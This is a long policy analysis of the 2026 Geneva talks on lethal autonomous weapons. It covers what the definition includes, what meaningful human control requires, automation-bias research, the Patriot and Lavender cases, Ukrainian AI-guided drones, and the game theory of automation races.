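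A better argument for treating these guns leniently is that the user is close by and can switch the system off, as the Dutch peace organisation PAX notes in *Increasing Complexity* (2023). The targets are also simple (munitions in the sky), so the operator is more likely to understand what might set the gun off. These are good reasons for lighter rules, but the gun is still just as autonomous.

Most states treat a landmine as outside the category. It reacts to whoever steps on it or drives past, without selecting among possible targets. Sari notes that another protocol to the same convention already regulates mines, which the United States gives as a reason to leave them out. China also cited victim-triggered weapons, which it traced to the First World War, as a reason not to require people to determine the moment of engagement. A mine that responds to the sound of a tank but not of a lorry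 is harder to classify. It matches a signal to a profile, much as Harpy does, so excluding it would be hard to justify except by citing the other protocol.

A networked set of sensors and launchers meets the definition if its parts can together find, choose and attack a target without human intervention, even if they are hundreds of kilometres apart. Pakistan accepted the phrase "operate together" on the understanding that it covered components in separate units. States may still dispute which parts of the network belong to the weapon.

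Software that only nominates targets falls outside the definition because it cannot engage them. UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes a vision program that draws a person's attention to objects but cannot act on them. If an army connects that program directly to a launcher, the two together become a LAWS. A draft in August 2024 would have included systems that only supported the three tasks, but the November version dropped this.

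The text is less clear about a system whose nominations an officer approves after a two-second glance at each. Its main sentence refers to "intervention" without setting a minimum of time or attention, so a click would probably be enough to keep the system outside the definition of LAWS. The report's provisions on human control concern LAWS and would then not apply, so an army could use this gap to avoid the rules that would make approval meaningful.

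### Where a networked weapon ends

Sari's main criticism concerns the phrase "operating together". The earlier drafts used the phrase "functionally integrated", which suggested to him that a component was part of the weapon only if the weapon needed it to operate. He gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station was not part of the weapon under the older wording. He argues that the new wording allows a much looser connection.

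In a modern network, one radar may detect a target, a second may confirm it, and whichever launcher is closest may fire. These roles can change from one attack to the next, so nobody can list the parts of the weapon in advance. Sari thinks the word "capable" widens the category further, because a sensor might fall within it simply by being able to contribute to an attack. He says this isn't necessarily a flaw. But it could oblige states to legally review equipment that nobody thinks of as a weapon, because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to check whether new weapons are lawful.

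The chair had already answered part of this on 31 August, when he said that "operate together" meant the same as the old phrase, "functionally integrated", and avoided a term that delegations understood differently. Britain agreed that the old phrase had no settled definition. The United Arab Emirates still thought the old phrase was technically more precise, and Bangladesh feared that the new one would create uncertainty about networks.

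The grammar of the adopted sentence counts somewhat against Sari's broadest reading, because "that is capable" of the three functions describes the combination. A weather station or a single radar therefore does not become a LAWS just because it could contribute to an attack. But a government still has to decide what belongs to the combination, and Sari is right that the chair's assurance does little to settle this.

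A treaty could count a component only if the system could not attack without it. This would exclude the weather station, but it fails for a network with redundant components. If any two of three radars are enough, the system can do without any one of them, so the test would exclude all three. A treaty could instead count every component that supplies the data or commands by which the system identifies, selects or engages a target. That would include the radars and normally exclude the weather station, although the station might count if the software used its data to tell a real target from a false one.

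### Other ways to draw the line

The Geneva text describes a category of weapons but does not say what to ban. The ICRC's May 2021 proposal would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would also ban autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people. For all other autonomous weapons, it would limit the targets, the duration and area of operation, and the scale of use. Armies could use them only where no civilians are present, and only with a human able to supervise them and switch them off in time.

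In a July 2022 working paper, China divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. It listed five features of the unacceptable kind: the weapon is lethal, no human controls it at any point in its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but people can suspend it at any time and it complies with international humanitarian law.

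China seems to require all five features together, which makes the unacceptable category very small. Any weapon that kills indiscriminately is already illegal, so a ban on weapons with all five features would add almost nothing to existing law. The two categories also leave a gap, because a weapon that nobody can stop but that attacks only warships belongs to neither.

The January 2023 text of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which Sari quotes, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. This definition is wider than the Geneva one because it does not mention identifying targets or killing. The directive separately defines semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. That is close to the line in sub-paragraph (a),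 except that the directive's definition depends on what the weapon is "intended" to do. The directive does not ban any type of weapon, but senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them.

The table applies the three approaches to four weapons.

| Weapon | ICRC | China, 2022 | US directive, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A border gun that fires at people by itself, with a supervisor who can stop it | Banned | Acceptable if it complies with IHL | Allowed after senior review |
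| A munition that hunts radars and that nobody can call off | Contrary to the limits on human supervision | In neither category | Allowed after senior review, if it keeps to a set time and area |
| A drone that attacks vehicles and changes its own targeting in ways its users cannot predict, though they can stop it | Banned | Not clearly unacceptable, because people can stop it | Unlikely to pass review |
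| A ship's gun that shoots down missiles under the crew's supervision | Allowed with limits | Acceptable | Allowed, usually without senior review |

The sharpest disagreement is over the border gun. The ICRC would ban it even if it made fewer mistakes than a guard, while China and the United States could both deploy it. But the ICRC's ban might not cover a drone programmed to attack vehicles with people in them. The Geneva text puts that drone and the border gun in the same category, though it forbids neither.

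A treaty could take its scope from the Geneva text and its bans from the ICRC. Agreeing on the bans would be much harder than agreeing on the scope. China and the United States could join the consensus on paragraph 25 without giving up any weapons, which probably made agreement easier.

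## Saying what human control requires

A treaty can reserve the decision to attack for humans and still change very little. Suppose software marks a house on an officer's screen, and the officer has ten seconds to press "approve" or "reject". The screen shows a confidence score but none of the evidence behind it. The officer must explain rejections in writing, but not approvals. A human makes every decision, yet the army would probably hit the same houses without the officer.

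Roff and Moyes (2016) started from two premises in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for delegates in Geneva. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not really in control. A treaty therefore has to state what the person must know and be able to do, in terms that somebody else can check.

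### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgment"

According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, the British organisation Article 36 put the phrase "meaningful human control" at the centre of the debate. It wanted the law to require such control over each individual attack. The word "meaningful" implied that clicking to approve an attack as a formality was not enough, but it didn't specify how much more a person had to do. Writers who developed the idea asked for predictable and reliable technology, adequate testing, trained operators and a chance to intervene in time.

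Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) pointed out that attempts to define human control exactly tended to be too loose or too strict. A Dutch approach, which placed control with commanders at the planning stage, is too loose. It does little about targets that appear after planning, and it leaves the weapon unrestrained after release, perhaps among civilians. A single protocol for every autonomous weapon is too strict, because it demands the same supervision in very different situations.

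Diplomats tried to avoid this problem with another adjective. In the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was necessary to ensure that the weapons complied with international law. The new phrase allowed supervision to vary with the weapon and the setting, and "judgement" made explicit that a person has to think about the law as well as operate a switch. But the phrase no longer suggested any minimum, so a government that thinks the context calls for very little control can meet the standard with very little.

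The United States objected even to this version. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that it complained the phrase was new, that international humanitarian law (IHL) did not require it and that states understood it in different ways. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that in March 2026 American delegates refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. They argued that no single threshold could fit every weapon and mission, and that too much attention to technical control could obscure the commander's responsibility.

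At the group's last session, which began on 31 August 2026, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed reversing the phrase to "control and human judgment", so that "human" no longer describes "control". The United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the delegates' arguments. Israel liked the new order because the old one encouraged people to think of ongoing human control over a running weapon. Britain argued that human control is only one of the controls a state applies to its forces, and that human judgment in applying the law matters most.

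Pakistan replied that a bare "control" might suggest that a machine could control itself. It said that only people could set the area, the duration and the target profile. Norway was also wary, since it already regarded "human judgment and control" as a major concession. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, asked states to attach "human" to both nouns.

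As a partial remedy, the chair added to his text that human beings exercise the control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine that the attack will comply with the law. This moved the argument to the more important question of whether such a determination is enough. If it is, a government could treat its duty as done once an officer had judged in good faith that the attack would be lawful, whatever the munition detected later. Norway pointed out that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires constant care, which can mean judging again when circumstances change.

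Ireland therefore proposed that people must remain able to act on their judgment throughout the operation. Singapore objected that this was impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds, and that it contradicted the idea of autonomy. Norway thought the proposal was less demanding than Singapore did. On Norway's reading, if the law requires a judgment at some point, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point.

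Pakistan then drew probably the most useful distinction in the debate, between care, which is a standard of conduct, and capacity, which is an ability to act. A commander may take great care before launching a munition that nobody can recall, and still be unable to stop it when a school bus drives into the search area. Capacity also suits a treaty better because somebody can test it, for example by sending a stop signal and timing the response. Singapore's objection is still a good one for missile defence, where operators can realistically only switch the system off between attacks.

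The report the group adopted on 4 September keeps the reversed phrase. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch later told delegates that the report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law applicable in armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counts this among the report's positive elements but calls the report as a whole significantly watered down. The ICRC still uses the older phrase, "meaningful human control".

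### Türkiye's reading

Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye said that, in its understanding, "control and human judgment" sets no legal standard beyond existing IHL and does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript. Türkiye reads the word "must" in the report as restating obligations that each state already has.

This matters because states have different legal obligations. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the source of Norway's argument about constant care. It also declined to accept that the report's wording reflects customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. On Türkiye's reading, two armies could use the same munition under the same sentence of the report and have different obligations.

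Other states don't have to accept this reading, but a non-binding report gives them little to refute it with. Even the ICRC, which wants a binding treaty, does not describe human control as a new standard. It told delegates that existing law already obliges people to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of their weapons, and that this does not always mean direct control over the weapon itself. So both appeal to existing law but disagree about what it requires. An army's duties then depend less on the phrase than on the measures listed after it.

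### What happened to the measures

The December 2025 draft listed measures states should take to ensure control. The table follows these measures through 2026. It is based on the transcripts, the two Human Rights Watch documents and the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which discusses the July draft.

| Measure in December 2025 | What happened in 2026 |
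|---|---|
| Limits on target types, duration and area | Still in the chair's proposal at the last session |
| Limit on the number of engagements | In the July draft, but missing from the chair's proposal at the last session, and several delegations asked for it back |
| Use only against military objects | Gone by July |
| No significant change of mission parameters without a human | Still in the text on the day of adoption |
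| Timely deactivation, or self-destruction | In the July draft, as the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon |
| Testing and training, so that people understand the weapon | The final report requires that people can understand its use and expected effects, but omits predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability |
| A responsible chain of command | Still in the draft of 3 September, but the final report omits ethical considerations |

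Delegates also disagreed about whether the list was compulsory. Israel, Canada and South Korea did not regard every item as an obligation. The ICRC and Egypt insisted that the measures could not be optional, and Bangladesh feared that expressions such as "can limit" would turn safeguards into choices. The chair's introductory sentence made the measures neither mandatory nor optional, which Norway called "quite clever". That wording is a poor basis for a treaty, because an army could choose training from the list and leave out the off switch.

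Even if they became obligations, most of the measures would need more detail before anyone could test them. The ICRC acknowledged that the limits on scale set no maximum area or time. A treaty could require the order for each mission to state an area, an expiry time and a maximum number of attacks, so it may not need one figure for all weapons. Norway wanted to limit how many attacks a weapon can make before someone reauthorises it, as a practical way to keep the weapon's behaviour in line with the commander's intent.

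The United States already has a rule of this kind. Its Directive 3000.09, quoted in the Tech4Humanity Lab's *Automating Death* (2025), calls for weapons that complete their attacks within the time their commanders and operators intended. A weapon that can't do this should stop or ask an operator before continuing. A tester could check this by delaying the target's arrival. The United States opposed the words "human control" more than any other country did, but its own policy accepts one of the more testable duties that those words might imply.

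The limit on target types would have been among the most useful. The ICRC wants to confine autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bus that carries soldiers is a lawful target only while it carries them, and the software may strike the bus after it has returned to its normal route. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object between the order and the attack.

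The rule on mission parameters is meant to stop a weapon from changing its own task. In December it expressly covered learning during a mission. Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate IHL, because a lawful update might occur within limits people had set beforehand. Türkiye understands the adopted rule to allow autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within parameters a human has authorised. Autonomous navigation is fairly harmless, but a drone that fires at anyone who threatens it can attack a target no officer considered. A treaty should specify whether permission for self-protection includes the use of force.

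A deactivation requirement needs a deadline. The December text called for deactivation "in a timely manner and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction, so a manufacturer could offer either. If a munition's only safeguard is to destroy itself after six hours, its operator can't stop it in the second hour. Testers could send the stop command at random moments, with the radio link jammed in some trials, and record how long the weapon takes to deactivate. They should also record what it does when no command arrives.

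The cuts to the testing provisions leave armies without a standard that weapons must meet in tests. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, some delegations did not regard terms such as predictability as agreed terms in international humanitarian law. The ICRC considered predictable and reliable targeting essential to meaningful control, with good reason. An officer who learns in training that a weapon misidentifies one lorry in twenty can decide where it is safe to use. If nobody has measured the error rate, the officer has to guess. A treaty could let each army choose its own acceptable error rate but require it to do so before the tests begin.

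### A worked example of the search area

In a hypothetical example, a loitering munition searches 20 square kilometres for army lorries. The area contains 60 civilian vehicles, and the software wrongly matches 1 percent of them to its target profile, so the expected number of wrongful matches is 60 × 0.01, or 0.6. If an officer confines the search to 2 square kilometres with the same density of traffic, the area will contain six civilian vehicles, and the expected number falls to 0.06.

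More generally,

$$E = p \times d \times A \times n$$

where *E* is the expected number of wrongful matches, *p* is the error rate, *d* is the number of civilian vehicles per square kilometre, *A* is the area, and *n* is the number of complete sets of traffic the munition sees during its search. In the example, *d* is 3 and *n* is 1.

Most of the Geneva limits reduce one of these terms. A rule that the munition may attack only tanks should lower *p*, since few civilian vehicles look like tanks. A time limit lowers *n*. If new traffic replaces all 60 vehicles every hour, a six-hour search of the larger area gives 3.6 expected wrongful matches. A limit on the number of engagements caps how many matches can become attacks, though it does not change *E*. A munition with one warhead can make at most one wrongful attack, while a drone with ten missiles might make several.

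The sum assumes that the munition examines each vehicle once, with the same error rate for all of them. Real errors tend to cluster. The software may confuse one model of delivery van with an army lorry, making it safe on most roads but dangerous near a depot full of those vans. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrongful match would be 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 percent, in the larger area and about 6 percent in the smaller one.

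It also assumes that an error rate from testing still holds amid smoke, dust and decoys. The smaller area helps only if the vehicles are spread evenly. If those 2 square kilometres surround a market, they could contain all 60 vehicles, and limiting the area would gain the officer nothing.

A wrongful match may not kill anyone, because the munition may find a real lorry first or an operator may call off the attack. Even with a figure of 0.06, an attack must be proportionate to be lawful. But a calculation like this gives the officer specific things to decide before launch. An army could require one for every mission, with a source for each number.

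### How people treat a machine's advice

When a treaty relies on a person to approve each of an algorithm's recommendations, its value depends on whether people can resist bad advice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after seeing a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system.

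People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, then levelled off among those who knew the most. A brief introductory course might therefore make operators more likely to trust AI too much. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey with no lives at stake, so the results show a tendency, not how often officers would make the same mistake.

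Colin Holbrook and colleagues made the task more like a drone strike in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants briefly saw aerial images marked as showing enemies or civilians. They then classified one of the images without its mark and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot gave them advice, and they could reconsider. Although the advice was random, they changed their minds in most cases when the robot disagreed with them. About 70 percent of their first answers were right, compared with about half of their final ones.

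In both experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. Requiring officers to record their own view first would therefore help less than one might hope, though it would show how often they deferred to the machine.

Expertise doesn't remove the problem either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose with help from a language model. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. That group scored about 73 percent, against 85 percent for the others. The trial was small and in a different profession, but it suggests that the training provisions in the Geneva text can't be relied on heavily by themselves.

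Deferring to a machine can be the right choice. If software identifies aircraft correctly 95 percent of the time and an officer manages 80 percent, an officer who simply agrees with the software will usually do better than one who relies on his own judgment. The officer adds something only when he has information the software lacks, such as a change of flight plan that morning. A treaty should therefore require reviewers to have a separate source of information, since more time spent looking at the same picture may add nothing.

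### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot air defence system had two well-documented failures during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both men aboard. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide and accepted the classification.

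An inquiry by Britain's Ministry of Defence found several contributing causes. The criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, the crew's training and rules of engagement were inadequate, and the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew could not easily compare what they saw with what others saw.

On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre recounts that the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. A commander ordered the crew to ready the launchers, apparently only as a preparation. But the system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready.

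The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was formally in the loop. In the F/A-18 case, a commander gave an order without realising that it removed the last human decision. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. It recommended involving operators more. The December 2025 draft in Geneva included a request for "understandable human-machine interfaces", which might have helped in the F/A-18 case. A treaty could make this requirement testable by having crews state, at random points in an exercise, what the system would do if they did nothing.

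More human control does not prevent every disaster of this kind. In the Vincennes case that Arkin cited, the ship's computers correctly recorded that the Iranian airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. People with access to accurate data decided to shoot it down, killing the 290 people on board.

### Twenty seconds a target

The Lieber Institute article describes a nominal review in Gaza, where Israeli personnel spent about twenty seconds on each person recommended by a program called Lavender, which had a reported error rate of 10 percent. The article concludes that even a flexible standard of human judgment can quickly erode when the number of targets is overwhelming.

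The 20-second figure first appeared in an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published in April 2024. He interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said he spent 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. The officers also said the army knew about the error rate from a manual check of several hundred names, and still approved the program's lists for general use.

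The Israeli military denied much of this. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, said it did not use AI to identify militants, and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. The twenty-second figure is a serious allegation from people who said they had done the work, not a finding by a court or official inquiry. One officer's habit also may not have been typical.

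If the allegations are accurate, the review could catch few mistakes. One person could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At an error rate of 10 percent, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked, and checking that the target was male would have caught only the women among them. Officers who spent five minutes on the same check would not have caught any more. So a treaty that set only a minimum review time would miss the main problem, which was that the officers checked only whether the target was male.

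The Geneva measures would not have applied either, because they do not cover software that only recommends targets. A treaty would need a separate rule for recommendations. The Lieber Institute article suggests minimum review protocols, more explainable systems and stricter control of high-risk functions.

### Signs that control is only nominal

Several signs can help an army, or a commission investigating one, to recognise a review that exists only on paper:

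- Reviewers approve nearly every recommendation.
- A review takes seconds, even when the attack is not urgent.
- Reviewers see the machine's conclusion but not the evidence for it.
- They can't refuse in practice, because refusal requires a superior's permission or damages a career.
- Nobody can stop the attack after approval, although there is time to do so.

None of these signs is conclusive. A high approval rate may just mean that the software is very good. It is suspicious if reviewers reject fewer recommendations than the software gets wrong. If 10 percent of recommendations are wrong and reviewers reject only 1 percent, they are missing at least nine out of ten errors. A quick review may be reasonable if the reviewer has watched the target for days. A reviewer who rejects many recommendations may be rejecting them carelessly, or working with poor software.

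A better test is to plant mistakes. Airport security services insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. An army could similarly add false recommendations to its exercises, such as an ambulance labelled as a missile carrier, and count how many the reviewers reject. If reviewers approve 95 out of 100 false recommendations, the army has no good reason to call the arrangement human control. The exercise should use the same workload and time pressure as a real operation, since mistakes are easier to spot when reviewers have plenty of time.

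The power to refuse is harder to test because it depends on what happens to the reviewer afterwards. The rule could let any reviewer block an attack without permission, and require any officer who overrules a refusal to sign for that decision by name. An army could then check what happened to the reviewers who refused. If they all lost their posts within a month, their successors will know that they are expected to approve attacks.

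## Weighing human control against speed and efficiency

An army that gives its reviewers time to catch mistakes will be slower to attack. Human control also requires trained staff and, for remotely operated weapons, a communications link that an enemy can jam. It may reduce accuracy if the software aims better than the person. Commanders will cite these drawbacks as arguments against any treaty, so its drafters need to know how large the drawbacks are and how far money can reduce them.

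### Seconds and reviewers

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, slightly below the speed of sound, the missile arrives in about 83 seconds. At 900 metres a second, it arrives in about 28 seconds.

The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. The time left for a decision is

$$t = \frac{d}{v} - a - b$$

where *d* is the distance at which the radar detects the missile, *v* is the missile's speed, *a* is the time the radar needs to establish a track, and *b* is the time an interceptor needs to reach the missile. If *a* is 8 seconds and *b* is 12, the crew has 63 seconds to decide about the slower missile and 8 about the faster one. In 63 seconds an officer can look up the airliners in the area and call another ship. In 8 seconds the officer can press a button.

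Better sensors would give the crew more time. If a radar aircraft detected the faster missile at 100 kilometres, the crew would have about 91 seconds. Earlier warning would therefore reduce the apparent need for autonomy, though many navies can't afford the aircraft.

Attacks usually raise a different problem, the number of targets. Three reviewers who each need a minute per target can clear 180 an hour. If software nominates 300 targets in one hour, the reviewers need 100 minutes to clear them. If it nominates 300 every hour, the backlog grows by 120 an hour, and after four hours a new nomination waits 2 hours and 40 minutes for review.

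The army could cut each review to 36 seconds. It could add two reviewers, which is just enough for the average rate of nominations, but they come in bursts, and a team with no spare capacity never catches up after one. Or it could leave 120 targets an hour alone. Commanders may dislike this last option because every nomination looks like an opportunity. But the army's own software created this deadline, unlike the one an enemy imposes by firing a missile, and the army can set the software to nominate fewer targets.

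### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

The best recent evidence on what autonomy gains in war comes from small attack drones in Ukraine. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone watches its camera feed through goggles and steers it into the target. With terminal guidance, the pilot still flies the drone to the area and finds the target, but then marks it on the screen and flips a switch, and an onboard computer tracks the target's image and takes over the steering. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a module for this that costs $50 to $100, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by the Washington think tank CSIS.

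The last part of the flight is the hardest to control by radio. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds, long enough for a lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour to move 33 to 50 metres. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within about 200 to 300 metres, and hills or buildings can block the signal as the drone descends.

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack on a warehouse where a Russian drone team was thought to be hiding. Jammers had stopped two ordinary drones. A third, a Bumblebee with terminal guidance, lost its signal on the way down but still hit the wall. Nobody could tell whether it had harmed any soldiers.

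CSIS says autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. These figures come from interviews, not test data, though the Ukrainian military units and companies interviewed agreed on them. CSIS also says one or two drones can now do the work of eight or nine, but this roughly follows from the two success rates, so it may not be separate evidence.

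The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. According to the same report, highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without the software, so it might not even double their hits. Technicians told the *Times* that AI-guided weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. But skilled pilots are scarce. A soldier can learn to use the guidance in a day or less, while the basic Ukrainian course for drone pilots takes about five weeks.

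There are other reasons to be cautious about these hit rates. A Ukrainian official predicted the figure of about 80 percent in a 2024 Reuters report, carried by The Christian Science Monitor, before it was reported as a finding. The Fourth Law claims two to four times as many hits for about 10 percent more cost, but Defence Matters notes that nobody has published independent test data. A claim of over 70 percent for the Bumblebee comes from a sales pamphlet, according to DroneXL (2026). RBC-Ukraine, citing *Le Monde*, reports that all of the first ten test launches of The Fourth Law's module hit their targets. A drone with an 80 percent hit rate would hit all ten about one time in nine.

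Soldiers also have a reason to credit the software. Ukrainian units earn points for confirmed hits and spend them on equipment. Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* says they get an extra point if the drone had the guidance system.

In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025), a volunteer with nothing to sell, gives his own count from six months on a team that flew its drones manually. Forty-three percent of sorties hit the intended target. Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent, and interference from other drones or Ukrainian jammers brought down at least 6 percent more. Excluding those losses, 43 of every 63 sorties hit the target, or 68 percent.

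If guidance had solved every radio problem, it might have raised this team's rate from 43 percent to nearly 70. That makes the CSIS figure look plausible, if a little high. The comparison is rough, because terminal guidance can't help a drone that loses its signal before the pilot has found the target, and another weapon had already hit most of the team's targets. Jajcay's rate also falls to between 20 and 30 percent if it includes missions the team had to decline, so someone could easily make the rate before guidance look worse by counting them.

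Most drone missions can fail even if the hit rate at the end of a flight is high. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* cites an estimate by RUSI, a British research institute, that about a tenth of long-range drones reach their targets even when they saturate or break through the defences.

More recent reports show how widely Ukraine uses the technology, but they give no better hit rates. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, writes that AI guidance spread to short-range drones in 2025 and to medium-range ones in 2026, and that it largely solved the jamming problem Jajcay had described. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, cites an unnamed defence source who told the publisher Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet medium-range drones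 in three months, most of them with AI guidance. RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from Singapore, counts 130 strikes by medium-range drones on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026. These two figures can't be combined into a hit rate because they cover different periods and targets.

### What the evidence means for a treaty

Terminal guidance clearly helps, at least against jamming, but most of the gain comes after a person has chosen the target. A source close to the Bumblebee's maker told Janes (2026) that the software identifies possible targets and the operator chooses among them. Under the text agreed in Geneva, a drone used this way is not an autonomous weapon, because a person has determined the specific target. The hit rates are therefore weak evidence of what an army would gain by letting software choose targets too.

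Ukraine itself seems to limit how far it automates. According to another DroneXL report (2026), it deliberately has humans choose the targets of its deep-strike drones, which spend hours over civilian areas. This may not last. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as next year.

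Terminal guidance reduces the chance to call off an attack. The *Times* reports that early versions of one company's module could lock on to a target from 400 metres, and that by the summer of 2025 it could do so from 2,000 metres. At 25 metres a second, a drone covers the shorter distance in 16 seconds and the longer one in 80. If a jammer has cut the link, nobody can stop the drone in that time, even if a child walks up to the target. A treaty that permits terminal guidance should therefore limit how long a drone may fly after its last contact with the operator.

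Armies can also avoid jamming by controlling a drone through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind it. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these made up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used in September 2026, up from about 20 percent. The cable keeps a human in control until impact, but it can snag, and the drone can't easily circle or turn back.

The cable has also become expensive. The Kyiv Independent reports that a 50-kilometre spool has risen from about $300 to about $2,500, while an ordinary radio-controlled drone can cost as little as $350. A guidance module costs a small fraction of the spool's price. Both sides import most of their cable from China, so Chinese export restrictions could push both armies towards autonomy. Governments that want humans to stay in control might achieve more by subsidising cable than by adding another provision to a treaty.

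### The fear of being slower

A government that dislikes autonomous weapons may still build them because it expects its rival to. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, told the *Times* that Ukraine must field AI-powered drones quickly and in large numbers or risk defeat. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* quotes a similar warning from Valerii Zaluzhnyi, the country's former commander-in-chief.

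A simple game shows how this fear works. Countries A and B each decide whether to keep human approval for attacks or automate them. The payoffs in the table are only illustrative, and each cell lists A's first and B's second.

| | B keeps human approval | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human approval** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A automates** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries do best if both show restraint. But a country that keeps human approval while its rival automates gets nothing. If A thinks the probability that B will show restraint is *p*, A should do the same only if

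$$4p \ge 3p + 2(1-p)$$

which means that *p* must be at least two-thirds. Two governments that would both prefer restraint will still automate if each thinks the other has only an even chance of holding back.

Katzke and Futerman call this kind of game a trust dilemma. They argue that a race to build superintelligence is one, because even the winner would face grave dangers, including losing control of what it had built. This argument is much weaker for drones, since an army that automates while its rivals don't may win more battles.

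Suppose the payoff for automating alone is 5 instead of 3. Now each country does better by automating, whatever the other does. Both end up with 2, although both would get 4 if neither automated. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone can't solve it, because each country would automate even if it were sure that the other would not.

Several things can change the result. One is the chance of discovery. If B has a probability *q* of discovering that A has automated, and then automates as well, A's expected payoff from cheating falls from 5 to

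$$5(1-q) + 2q = 5 - 3q$$

This is less than 4 when *q* is above one-third, which makes the game a trust dilemma again, so restraint is possible but not guaranteed. Such cheating is hard to detect when the only difference is software.

Another approach is to make it less dangerous to be the slower side. If the payoff for being the only side to keep human approval rises from 0 to 1 in the original table, each government needs only an even chance that the other will show restraint, rather than a two-thirds chance. Longer-range radar and cable-controlled drones both help, and they are unusually practical because a country can buy them without its rival's agreement.

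Accidents may also make automation less attractive than it first appears. An army gains less from automating when its rivals do not if its drones sometimes attack its own troops or start a clash its government did not want. Governments could make restraint easier by sharing reports of such accidents, although few will want to publish their failures.

The game assumes that both countries prefer mutual restraint to mutual automation. This may not be true of an outnumbered country. CSIS describes replacing soldiers with machines as an existential necessity for Ukraine, because Russia has far more people. If human approval requires staff that only the larger country can spare, the smaller one may prefer a war in which both automate. A treaty would then have to offer it something else, such as help with air defence or rules that let one operator approve attacks by several drones.

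### When delay is worth having

Delay can also improve a decision, because people learn things while they wait. On 16 October 1962, the first day of President Kennedy's discussions about Soviet missiles in Cuba, most of his advisers leaned towards an air strike. Six days later he announced a naval blockade instead. If he had needed to decide within an hour, he would probably have ordered the air strike.

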